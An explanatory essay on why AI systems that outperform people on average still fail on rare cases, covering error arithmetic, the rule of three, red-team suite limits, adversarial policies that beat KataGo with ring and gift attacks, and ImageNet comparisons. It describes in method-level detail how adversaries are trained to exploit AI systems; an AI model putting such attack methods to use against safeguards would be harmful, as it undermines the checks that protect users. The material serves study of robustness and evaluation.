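# Why AI systems that outperform people on average still make errors people would not, and whether they understand

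## How a system can beat people on average and fail on rare cases

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do better than people, on average, at many tasks, but they still fail at some things that almost anyone gets right. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the proof passed two separately written proof-checking programs without an error. In the same month, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reported the leading models' results on elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when a pass meant answering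 each of four closely related questions correctly four times.

Most of these systems are neural networks, programs that pass numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. The pixels of a photograph of a dog go in at the bottom layer, each layer multiplies its input by adjustable numbers called weights and passes the result up, and the top layer outputs the dog's breed. Engineers feed the network examples, called training data, and after each batch a separate program works out which weights contributed to the error and changes them slightly. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes the same procedure for a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the actual next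 word more probable. Further training on conversations, human ratings and worked tasks makes the model usable.

This procedure lowers the total error over the training data. A kind of case that makes up one example in ten thousand contributes very little to that total, so training can produce weights that work well on frequent cases and badly on rare ones.

Researchers test a network on examples held back from training, called a test set, and count how many it gets right. A benchmark is a fixed test set that many groups share so that they can compare their systems. One popular benchmark, GSM8K, consists of more than eight thousand school arithmetic problems. A well-known weakness of benchmarks is contamination, when test items or close copies of them end up in the training data. According to the essay in The Yale Review, GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023, did very well on programming problems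 from before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. But even an uncontaminated benchmark usually measures only average performance, as the share of correct answers.

### The arithmetic of averages

Sort the inputs a system meets into kinds. Its overall error is then the sum, over all the kinds, of each kind's share of the mix times the error rate on that kind:

overall error = (share₁ × error₁) + (share₂ × error₂) + …

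Suppose people make errors on 5% of cases, whether common or rare. A system makes errors on 1% of common cases, which make up 98% of the total, and on 50% of rare cases, which make up the other 2%. Its overall error rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 50%, or 1.98%. That is less than half the human rate, even though the system errs ten times as often as people do on the rare cases.

| | Common cases | Rare cases | Overall, if 2% are rare | Overall, if 20% are rare |
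|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| System | 1% | 50% | 1.98% | 10.8% |

About half of the system's errors come from rare cases, which make up one fiftieth of the total. If its engineers removed every error on the common cases, the overall error rate would nearly halve, from 1.98% to 1%, but the system would fail on rare cases as often as before.

The last column of the table shows the same system used where rare cases make up 20% of the mix. Its error rate is 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 50%, or 10.8%, more than double the human rate. The system and people have the same error rate when rare cases make up about 8% of the mix.

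A distribution shift is a difference between the mix of cases a system met in training or testing and the mix it meets in use. The proportions may change, as in the example, or cases may appear of a kind absent from the training data. Much of machine learning theory assumes that no such shift occurs. *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (Mitchell, 2020) points out that the theory requires training and test examples to be drawn independently from the same distribution. Developers can reduce the difference by collecting data from a trial release, but data from a trial in spring contains nothing about what users will want in autumn.

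A system also often faces a long tail of thousands of different rare situations, rather than just one kind. Each is rare, but together they make up a real share of what the system encounters. "Rare cases" in the table could mean a single unusual situation or the whole tail, and the result would be the same.

All of this concerns average-case performance, which is how often a system succeeds on the usual mix of cases. Worst-case performance is how it does on the inputs that are hardest for it, including inputs that an opponent has searched for. An opponent who finds the 2% of cases where the example system fails half the time can present only those cases, which raises its error rate to 50%. If that 2% contains a smaller group on which the system always fails, a patient opponent can find that group and raise the rate to 100%. The 1.98% error rate is still correct for the usual mix, but it doesn't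 apply when an opponent chooses the cases.

### How little a clean test rules out

A system can pass many tests and still fail on rare cases. If it fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent tests, the chance that it passes all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate consistent with a perfect score at 95% confidence. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is close to −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result called the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be one in a hundred.

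Medical researchers have used the rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to use it. Keyhole surgery was booming at the time, and some surgeons were claiming series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. A complication that has not occurred in a finite series of patients may still occur in a later patient.

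AI developers are in much the same position when they test whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates which failure rates eight public test suites can rule out. No harmful answers to 520 prompts is compatible with a true rate of 0.57%, or one in 174. Even a perfect score on the largest suite, which has 2,100 prompts, is compatible with a rate of one in 701. A model that answers harmfully once in a thousand times has a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers on a suite of 313 prompts, and a tester who wants that chance under 5% needs about 3,000 prompts. For failures as frequent as one in a hundred, 299 prompts are enough, so the existing suites are adequate for detecting fairly common failures but weak for rare ones.

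Rare failures are harder to rule out when they belong to a particular kind of case, because only tests of that kind count towards *n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, applies the rule this way to subgroups of patients by age or sex. If the system in the table were given a benchmark of 1,000 items drawn from the usual mix, about 20 would be rare cases. Even if it got all 20 right, the exact version of the formula would still allow an error rate of 14% on that kind of case (the shortcut 3/*n* is slightly off for numbers this small). For a kind of case that comes up once in 10,000, the benchmark would contain no examples nine times out of ten.

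The scale of use also exposes rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A failure that occurs once in a million queries would almost certainly not appear in a test of a thousand, but a service with a billion queries a day would produce about a thousand such failures daily, even without an adversary or distribution shift. Jones and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of risk. Worst-query risk is the failure probability of the most dangerous query among those asked. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when users ask every query once. Aggregate risk can be high even when each query looks safe, because small probabilities add up over enough attempts.

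Measuring a rare failure rate takes even more tests than setting an upper limit on it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% of its value takes some ten million samples. Small differences in failure rate matter when a system has many users. Over a million queries, a system with 99.9% accuracy fails about 1,000 times and one with 99.999% accuracy fails about 10 times, yet both would score close to 100% on a benchmark of ordinary size.

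Testers can partly get around this problem when failures have some structure. Kim and colleagues took arithmetic problems from GSM8K, replaced the names and numbers with blanks, and generated about 100,000 versions of each problem. Three small language models answered them repeatedly, with a majority vote to remove random slips. The remaining errors were clustered. In one problem, a juggler has 168 balls, half are golf balls, and some fraction of the golf balls are blue. About 82% of the failures of one model, gpt-oss-20b, came when that fraction was 2/7. It correctly computed 84 golf balls but then took two sevenths of 84 to be 12 instead of 24. Other fractions rarely caused errors. When failures cluster like this, a tester can start with evenly spread inputs, sample increasingly from the values that appear among the errors, and correct for the uneven sampling at the end. In the best case,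 this cut the number of runs by a factor of 156. The method works because a word problem can be reduced to a few blanks, but nobody has a comparable list of blanks for everything that can appear on a street or in a conversation.

Jones and colleagues instead estimated the probability that each query would cause a failure, even if it had not yet caused one, and extrapolated the trend among the riskiest queries to larger numbers of queries. In most of their experiments, they calculated that probability from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of a harmful answer, which takes less computation than sampling answers repeatedly. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts can help a developer decide whether to release a model, but they assume that later queries come from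 the same distribution as the test queries and would be unreliable if that distribution changed.

### More errors, different errors, no understanding

People who point to the failures of AI systems often run together three claims:

- the system makes more errors on rare cases;
- it makes different errors from the ones people make;
- it does not understand what it is doing.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Counting errors by kind of case is enough to show that a system does worse on rare ones, and the arithmetic above uses only those counts. It would apply equally to a medical student who is quick and accurate with common illnesses but often wrong about unusual ones, and the student's mistakes would be familiar human ones. Showing that a system's errors are different from people's requires comparing the two on the same items. A pocket calculator hardly ever makes errors, but few people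 would say it understands arithmetic, so a claim about understanding also needs an account of what understanding is.

Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that human mistakes come at the edges of what someone knows, cluster by topic, get worse with tiredness, and often go along with an admission of ignorance. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get the next one wrong too, and may well say so beforehand. A language model's mistakes seem to them to be spread randomly across topics, and the model states them as confidently as its correct answers. They concede some overlap, since small changes in wording alter people's answers to polls as well as models' answers.

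"At random" is probably too strong, given the juggler example. The failures Kim and colleagues found were highly concentrated on one feature, the fraction 2/7, which no teacher would think of as a topic. Such errors would look random to anyone who sorted them by subject. So they may seem strange mostly because they follow a pattern that human experience doesn't help us guess.

The usual word for this unevenness is "jagged", which goes back to a working paper circulated in September 2023 and published in a journal in 2026. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment by researchers from Harvard Business School and other institutions. They gave realistic tasks to 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom had access to GPT-4. On 18 tasks within the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2%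 more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better results than those without it. On another task, chosen because it lay outside those abilities, they were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution. The "jagged frontier" is the boundary between the two sorts of task. It is jagged because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it, so it is difficult for a consultant to know when to trust the model.

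The term "jagged intelligence" appeared the following summer. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces it to a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on 25 July 2024. Karpathy wanted a term for how the best language models could solve complex mathematical problems but also get "very dumb" ones wrong, such as whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Three minutes later Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultants study, replied that his group had already called this the jagged frontier, and Karpathy answered that he might have come across it. The meaning had shifted slightly, from where AI helps or harms the people who use it to the abilities of the models themselves. Both terms rely on human standards of difficulty, so "jagged" describes a mismatch with people without explaining its cause.

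### Mitchell's argument from errors to understanding

The argument that such errors reveal a lack of understanding is older than either phrase. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, made it in the New York Times in November 2018, and a journal reprinted the essay the next year (Mitchell, 2019). The title, *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, borrows an image from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who had wondered whether AI would ever crash that barrier. The argument runs as follows.

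1. AI systems built on deep learning (training neural networks of many layers) make errors that people would not. Mitchell's phone heard "bareheaded man" and wrote "bear headed man". Google Translate, given a pig in a pen, put the pig into a French writing instrument.
2. These errors appear when an input differs, even slightly, from what the system met in training, and often the difference would not trouble a person at all. Programs with superhuman scores at a video game were lost when someone changed the background colour or moved the paddle. Attackers can look for such changes on purpose.
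3. People cope because they understand the situation. They have commonsense knowledge of how the world works and of what other people want, and they can generalise, form abstract concepts and draw analogies.
4. The systems lack understanding of this kind and rely on shallow features of the input, which is why they break.
5. Bigger networks and more data are unlikely to supply what is missing. Researchers will have to go back to studying intelligence itself, in people first of all.

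Mitchell reaches the fourth step by inference to the best explanation, treating the errors as evidence that understanding is missing and the missing understanding as their cause. The wording is also narrower than the headline, because Mitchell denies only that the programs understand "in any humanlike way".

Mitchell was more cautious when writing for other researchers. In October 2018 she, Barbara Grosz and Dawn Song brought thirty people from AI, psychology, philosophy and other fields to the Santa Fe Institute to discuss the question. In her report on the workshop, Mitchell writes only that a lack of understanding "may underlie" the unreliability of current systems, and she calls understanding ill-defined. The organisers had asked participants in advance whether anyone could protect a system against deliberately misleading inputs without giving it humanlike understanding, so they did not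 regard the link between such protection and understanding as settled.

The report adds an answer, missing from the newspaper essay, to the objection that these systems matched people on reading tests. Several participants argued that the tests contain accidental regularities, "cheap tricks" that let a program find the right answer without understanding the text as a reader would. Even the Winograd schemas, short puzzles designed to exclude such tricks, turned out to contain some. On this view, high scores are only weak evidence of understanding, though strange failures are evidence against it.

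Mitchell has since applied the argument to language models in the essay for The Yale Review. There, Mitchell draws a more limited conclusion from the unhumanlike errors, that any internal models of the world these systems may have are not like ours.

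## Go programs that beat champions and lose to a simple strategy

Go is a good test of Mitchell's argument that strange errors point to missing understanding, because the best Go programs are far stronger than any person on average and the final score shows which side's play failed. In 2022 researchers built a program that beats KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, in nearly every game, although human amateurs can beat the new program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, call the new program an adversarial policy, meaning a way of playing trained to make one particular opponent fail.

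### How KataGo plays

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. An empty point that a group encloses is an eye. The opponent can play there only if the move fills the group's last liberty, because otherwise the new stone would have no liberties. A group with two eyes is permanently safe, or "alive", because no single move fills both. When two groups without two eyes surround each other, they are in a capturing race, which the group with more liberties usually wins. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

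A ring is a group that forms a closed loop around enemy stones. It looks strong because the stones inside it are trapped. But if the opponent closes in from outside, the ring may run out of liberties before the stones inside do, and then the opponent captures the whole ring.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, explains how the program works in an interview that appeared in March 2026, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo*. A neural network takes in a board position and produces two outputs. The policy output gives each possible next move a probability, and the value output estimates each player's chance of winning. (People often call these the policy network and the value network, though in KataGo they share most of their layers.) KataGo then reads ahead by building a tree of possible moves and replies. Each step down the tree, in the basic form of the method, goes to the move *a* with the highest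 value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the positions the search has found so far by playing *a*, P(a) is the policy network's probability for *a*, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried *a*, N is the total number of tries for all moves, and c is a constant. The first term is larger for moves that have turned out well, and the second is larger for moves to which the policy network gives a high probability but which the search has seldom tried. Each trip down the tree is one visit, and more visits per move make KataGo stronger.

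KataGo learned by playing against itself. It chose every move by search, then trained its policy network to predict the moves the search preferred and its value network to predict the winner. As the networks improved, so did the search, which produced better games to learn from. By 2022, training had used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100, a data-centre chip. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without search plays at the level of a top-100 European player, and that with 4,096 search visits per move it plays much better than any human.

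Self-play doesn't guarantee that KataGo is safe from exploitation, even though each version trains against an opponent that can punish its mistakes. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge on a strategy no opponent can exploit, but the proof doesn't apply to KataGo because real training covers only a tiny fraction of Go's roughly 10¹⁷² positions.

### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues assumed that an attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but not see its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least that much access. They also kept the weights fixed, so KataGo could not learn from its losses.

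Their attacking program, the adversary, trained in much the same way as KataGo, but against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. The training rewarded any strategy that worked against KataGo, whether or not it was good Go.

The adversary's search also had to change. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies with its own policy network because the opponent is a copy of itself, but those predictions would be wrong against KataGo. So at each of KataGo's turns in the search tree, the adversary drew a reply from KataGo's policy network. This takes little compute but treats KataGo as a player that doesn't search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search for every reply, which multiplies the compute by KataGo's number of visits. The faster version was good enough for the main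 results.

The adversary started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against full-strength KataGo, leaving it little to learn from. The researchers therefore trained it against progressively stronger versions of KataGo, whose whole training history is public. They began with an early, weak version and moved to a later one whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold. Once the adversary could beat the latest network playing without search, they gradually gave KataGo more search visits per move.

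The first adversary took 20.4 chip-days to train, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. It secured one corner, left stray stones in the area KataGo controlled, and got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. The scoring rule, designed for computers, doesn't remove hopeless stones, so KataGo received no points for the area around them. Human players would normally agree that the stray stones were dead and count KataGo as the winner, so this "pass attack" is weak evidence about KataGo's judgement of Go positions. The attack also stopped working when the researchers barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

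The researchers then repeated the training against the patched KataGo, with just under 14% of the computation used to train KataGo itself. The new adversary found the cyclic attack, in which it builds a group that KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (no search) | 1,048 | 100% |
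| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo lost 1,048 games in a row when playing without search, so by the rule of three its true chance of winning such a game is below about 0.3%. The figure for ten million visits is much less exact because it comes from 50 games, and the adversary's true win rate there could be anywhere from about 58 to 84%. More search clearly helps KataGo, but at ten million visits a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. The adversary used only 600 visits per move, and giving it more didn't help.

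In a typical loss, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. This probably explains why search helps so little. The search uses the value network to judge the position at the end of each line of play. If the network rates the ring as safe, a line that ends before the capture looks like a win, and nothing in the search favours a move to save the ring.

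### A weak player that beats a strong one

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but amateurs beat the adversary. Some theorists had argued that such cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, become rarer in games like Go as the players get stronger. Wang and colleagues can also tell from the amateurs' wins that they found a specific weakness in KataGo, since a program that was simply better at Go would beat amateurs too.

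The adversary's win rate puts a lower limit on KataGo's exploitability, the game theory term for how much the best possible opponent could gain beyond the result of perfect play on both sides. Nobody can calculate the exact figure for a game as large as Go. A successful attack proves that KataGo has a weakness, but a failed one is only weak evidence that it has none, because a better attacker may succeed.

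Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against such programs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, then studied the adversary's games and used its method without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used ring attacks to beat several more leading programs.

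A person can learn the adversary's strategy and adapt it to a different program, so the adversary probably found more than a flaw peculiar to one set of weights or a precise sequence of moves that no person could follow.

### Why rings cause trouble

Wu's best guess is that Go networks learn a faulty way of counting. He described it on a Go players' forum, in the thread *Ars Technica article about go*. In effect, the network starts somewhere on a group and follows the stones in every direction, adding up eyes and liberties until the group ends. A ring has no end, so the network keeps going round it and counts one eye as two or more.

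Miscounting eyes is especially harmful. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* points out that groups with two or more eyes live in practically all the training data, whatever is around them. By contrast, a group with many liberties may still die, depending on its neighbours. So a network that counts one eye as two will be almost certain of a wrong answer, as KataGo was.

Wu estimates that the faulty rule works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. Some of the rings of stones in the remaining data live anyway, so training does little to make the network learn a harder rule that covers rings.

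Wu calls his account an oversimplification, and the evidence for it is indirect. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few sets of units in layer 26 differed strongly. Later training on ring positions changed much the same parts of the network. These results are consistent with a fault in one part of the calculation, but they don't show that the fault is in how the network counts eyes.

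### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers quickly responded with adversarial training, which means training a system on attacks against it. From December 2022 they started 0.08% of self-play games from hand-made positions with a ring attack already under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 a KataGo network beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games without search, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved networks, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

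In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then attacked KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received more than twice as much of this training. A new ring attack beat the December network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Its win rate fell to 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. KataGo's developers added positions from that attack to the training data, but another attack with a larger, more oblong ring won 56% of games against the May network at 65,536 visits.

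Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without rings, the gift attack, which won 91% of games against the December network at 512 visits. KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, but the recapture would repeat an earlier whole-board position, which Go's "superko" rule forbids. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. KataGo had trained with superko, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule makes illegal.

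The second defence was a nine-round arms race. In each round, KataGo trained until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, playing 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. Each new KataGo soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it had trained on. But the ninth adversary still won 42% of games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81% at 512 visits after training with less than 5% of the computation used to train the final KataGo. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds made KataGo harder to beat.

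For the third defence, they changed the design of the network. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points on the board. Such a network might evaluate groups by a local rule that fails when a ring stretches across the board, which Wu had suggested could be the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, whose layers can connect any point directly to any other, and trained it by self-play. It reached roughly the level of the best human players. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's site, reports that it won two of three games against professionals, although in one of those wins the human had agreed to avoid an opening pattern that had caused it problems earlier.

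The original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, beat the transformer program in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program with a ring. The program misjudged rings even on an 11-by-11 board, where information has less distance to travel.

So the weakness can occur without convolution. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper transformer or some other design might still avoid it, but they regard self-play as a likely remaining cause. The vulnerable programs they discuss appear to have self-play in common, and it can preserve an error that both sides make. If the value network rates rings as safe, both sides will tend not to attack them, though a different opponent might do so by chance. Few games will then show a ring dying, so training will do little to correct the network's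 estimate.

A 2025 experiment suggests that self-play isn't the whole explanation. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks for full-size Go on a million games between strong human players, without self-play. One network was convolutional, and the other mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Both played the original adversary 720 times, from 24 positions that already contained rings. The adversary's attack succeeded in 70.44% of games against the convolutional network but only 23.91% against the mixed one.

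The convolutional result shows that a network can have trouble with rings without ever playing itself. According to Wu, rings are also rare in professional games, so the common factor may be a lack of examples. The comparison with KataGo is rough, since both networks were only somewhat better than small KataGo networks and their games began with rings already on the board. The mixed network's result is encouraging, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against it, and KataGo's defences had also looked good against the original adversary.

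### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Wu says in the Go Magic interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He credits the added examples but says the deeper problem is unsolved, because some unusual combination of features can still defeat the network. The interview was published in March 2026 but may have been recorded a year or two earlier, since the interviewer says the original research came out "a year or two ago".

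The last attacks by Tseng and colleagues were on KataGo's network of May 2024, and the program has changed since then. Its update log lists two strong new networks from March and April 2026. A version built on transformers followed later that year, and the commercial analysis service AI Sensei promised its customers "fewer misreads in complicated fights" from it in *Transformers are here*. No test against ring attacks appears in the log or the announcement. The new networks may well be harder to beat this way, but greater strength alone is a poor reason to expect that the weakness has gone. The earlier vision transformer also lost to ring attacks, and each defended version of KataGo that Tseng and colleagues attacked lost many games to a newly trained adversary.

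### A missing concept or missing experience

If KataGo lacked only experience with rings, training on some kinds of ring should help it with others. The nine-round experiment comes close to testing this, and the result was mixed. The final network resisted one unfamiliar attack when it had 4,096 visits, but it often lost to the ninth adversary, whose ring had a smaller group inside it. A human player would find that ring about as easy to handle as the earlier ones. Tseng and colleagues conclude that these programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs easily learn, even though the programs trained on many examples in which it decides the game.

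In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, KataGo's developer gives more weight to the network's lack of experience with rings. Rings differ in size, in the number and kind of their eyes, in the state of the group inside, and in the liberties of every group around them, which together produce an enormous number of cases. Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, and even professionals misjudge some of them after a lifetime of study. But self-play produces many ordinary races and very few rings, and what the network learns from the races seems to carry over poorly to rings, so an adversary needs to find only one ring position that the network misjudges.

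The developer explains the gift attack in a similar way. The shape is fairly common and almost always harmless, because superko hardly ever affects the right move. When he changed the superko rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. The shape came up often enough in KataGo's training games, but the rule rarely mattered in them.

Lack of experience is a good explanation of how these errors arose. It also explains why a modest number of new examples is enough to defend against a fixed attack. The case for a missing concept is that KataGo keeps needing new examples for what a person would treat as the same problem. The evidence favours Tseng and colleagues on that narrower point. KataGo seems to have a rule for living groups that is excellent on ordinary shapes but doesn't extend reliably to rings. This doesn't mean that KataGo has no concept of a living group, or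 that its judgement of ordinary positions is shallow.

The choice of opponent also matters, because KataGo's near-total defeat came from an adversary trained to produce positions that are rare in normal play. The adversary's win rate is therefore almost no evidence of how often KataGo errs in ordinary games. Professionals and enthusiasts have used KataGo heavily since its release in 2019, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before their work. Nobody has tested a person in the same way. A researcher can't freeze a professional's memory and play thousands of games in search of a weakness, and a professional who lost to the same trick twice would start to look out for it. Still, the unusual test doesn't account for the error, because an amateur can see the danger to the ring while KataGo still estimates its chance of winning at 99%.

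People can also get rings wrong at first. Wu says the two-headed dragon, a ring that lives even though its eyes look false, confuses human players until someone explains it. After that, they usually pick up the idea from a few examples. KataGo gets no explanation and has to learn from positions and results alone. A fairer comparison would give beginners the same positions and results, without the explanation, and count how many they needed to learn the idea.

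## Image classifiers and the features they rely on

Finding KataGo's weakness took a specially trained opponent. Image classifiers, programs that sort photographs into a fixed list of categories, also fail on inputs found by deliberate search, but they make strange errors on ordinary photographs too. They are easier to compare with people, because a researcher can give a person and a program the same picture to identify.

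### The 2015 claim

Many of these comparisons use ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its yearly contest had 1,000 categories, from "red fox" to "letter opener", with about 1.2 million images for training and 100,000 for testing. A program made five guesses per image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which none of the five matched the label. The winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014, when Google's network GoogLeNet won. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (February 2015), He, Zhang and colleagues reported an error of 4.94%, which they believed was the first result to beat the published human figure of 5.1%.

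That human figure came from one person, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The annotator used a web page, built by Andrej Karpathy, that showed a test image next to the 1,000 categories, each with 13 example photographs. The annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500, at about one a minute. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100, got 12.0% of 258 images wrong, and nearly half of those errors came from overlooking the right category in the list. So the human error rate depended heavily on how much the annotator had practised. The sample was also far too small to separate 5.1% from 4.94%, because an error of 5.1% on 1,500 images is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 4 to 6%.

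He and colleagues wrote that a better score on this dataset did not make machine vision better than human vision in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects in cases that people find trivial.

GoogLeNet and the annotator also failed on different pictures. About 21% of GoogLeNet's errors on the 1,500 images involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a flower stem, and another 13% involved photographs with colour filters. The annotator made no errors on small or thin objects, but 37% of the annotator's errors were confusions between similar species or breeds, compared with 7% of GoogLeNet's. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, so its mix of images favoured a program trained on over a million labelled photographs.

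### Collecting the test again

Four years later Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs of about the same age from the same website, Flickr, and paid online workers to select those that matched each category. Every classifier they tried did worse on the new images. The best one's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%, counting only its first guess for each image.

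Years of tuning programs to the old test images do not seem to explain the drop in accuracy. If they did, the newest programs, which had benefited from the most tuning, should have done little better than older ones on the new images. But each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the programs hardly changed. Sampling error could not explain the drop either, because a test of 10,000 images is accurate to within about one point.

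Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and they traced much of the effect to the share of workers who had selected each one as an example of its category. The classifiers did about 2 points better than on the original test when the new set used the photographs selected most often (by 93% of workers on average), and about 12 points worse when that average was 73%. Both sets came from the same pool, and the researchers had removed incorrect images from both by hand. A distribution shift that few people would notice moved accuracy by 14 points, about as much as the gap between the worst and best convolutional networks of the preceding years.

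The new photographs might have been harder for people too. To find out, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues tested themselves in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). Five of them trained for about two months, with help from a 400-page guide and a dog-show judge, and then labelled 2,000 images, half from each test set. About 18% of the original images had more than one right answer (a photograph labelled "desk" may also show a screen and a mug), so they changed the scoring to accept any correct category.

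| Accuracy | Original test | New test | Original, objects only | New, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a standard network | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| Best network | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Five people (range) | 91.9–97.3% | 91.1–96.7% | 97.0–99.1% | 96.7–99.8% |

No person's overall accuracy differed by more than a percentage point between the two tests. The best network lost almost six points, although it had trained on a billion images from Instagram. The images that were hardest for people also differed from those that were hardest for networks. All five people misclassified the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey, while all 72 networks misclassified the same 27 images, most of them of objects, including a cup and a nail.

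By this measure the 2015 claim was premature, since the five people were 3 to 9 points better than the networks of the time. By 2020 the best networks were roughly level with trained people on the whole test but still behind on everyday objects. The five were not typical members of the public, and three of them had reviewed the test images months earlier, but the two who had never seen the images also beat the best network.

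### How training produces shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates one with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where stars appear instead of what they look like.

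A rule based on location and a rule based on shape both classify every training picture correctly, so the data can't determine which one the network learns. That depends on other things, such as the network's design. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network could not have learned the location rule. An ordinary test set doesn't show which rule a network learned, because it comes from the same source and contains the same coincidence of location and shape. Only pictures on which the two rules give different answers can show this.

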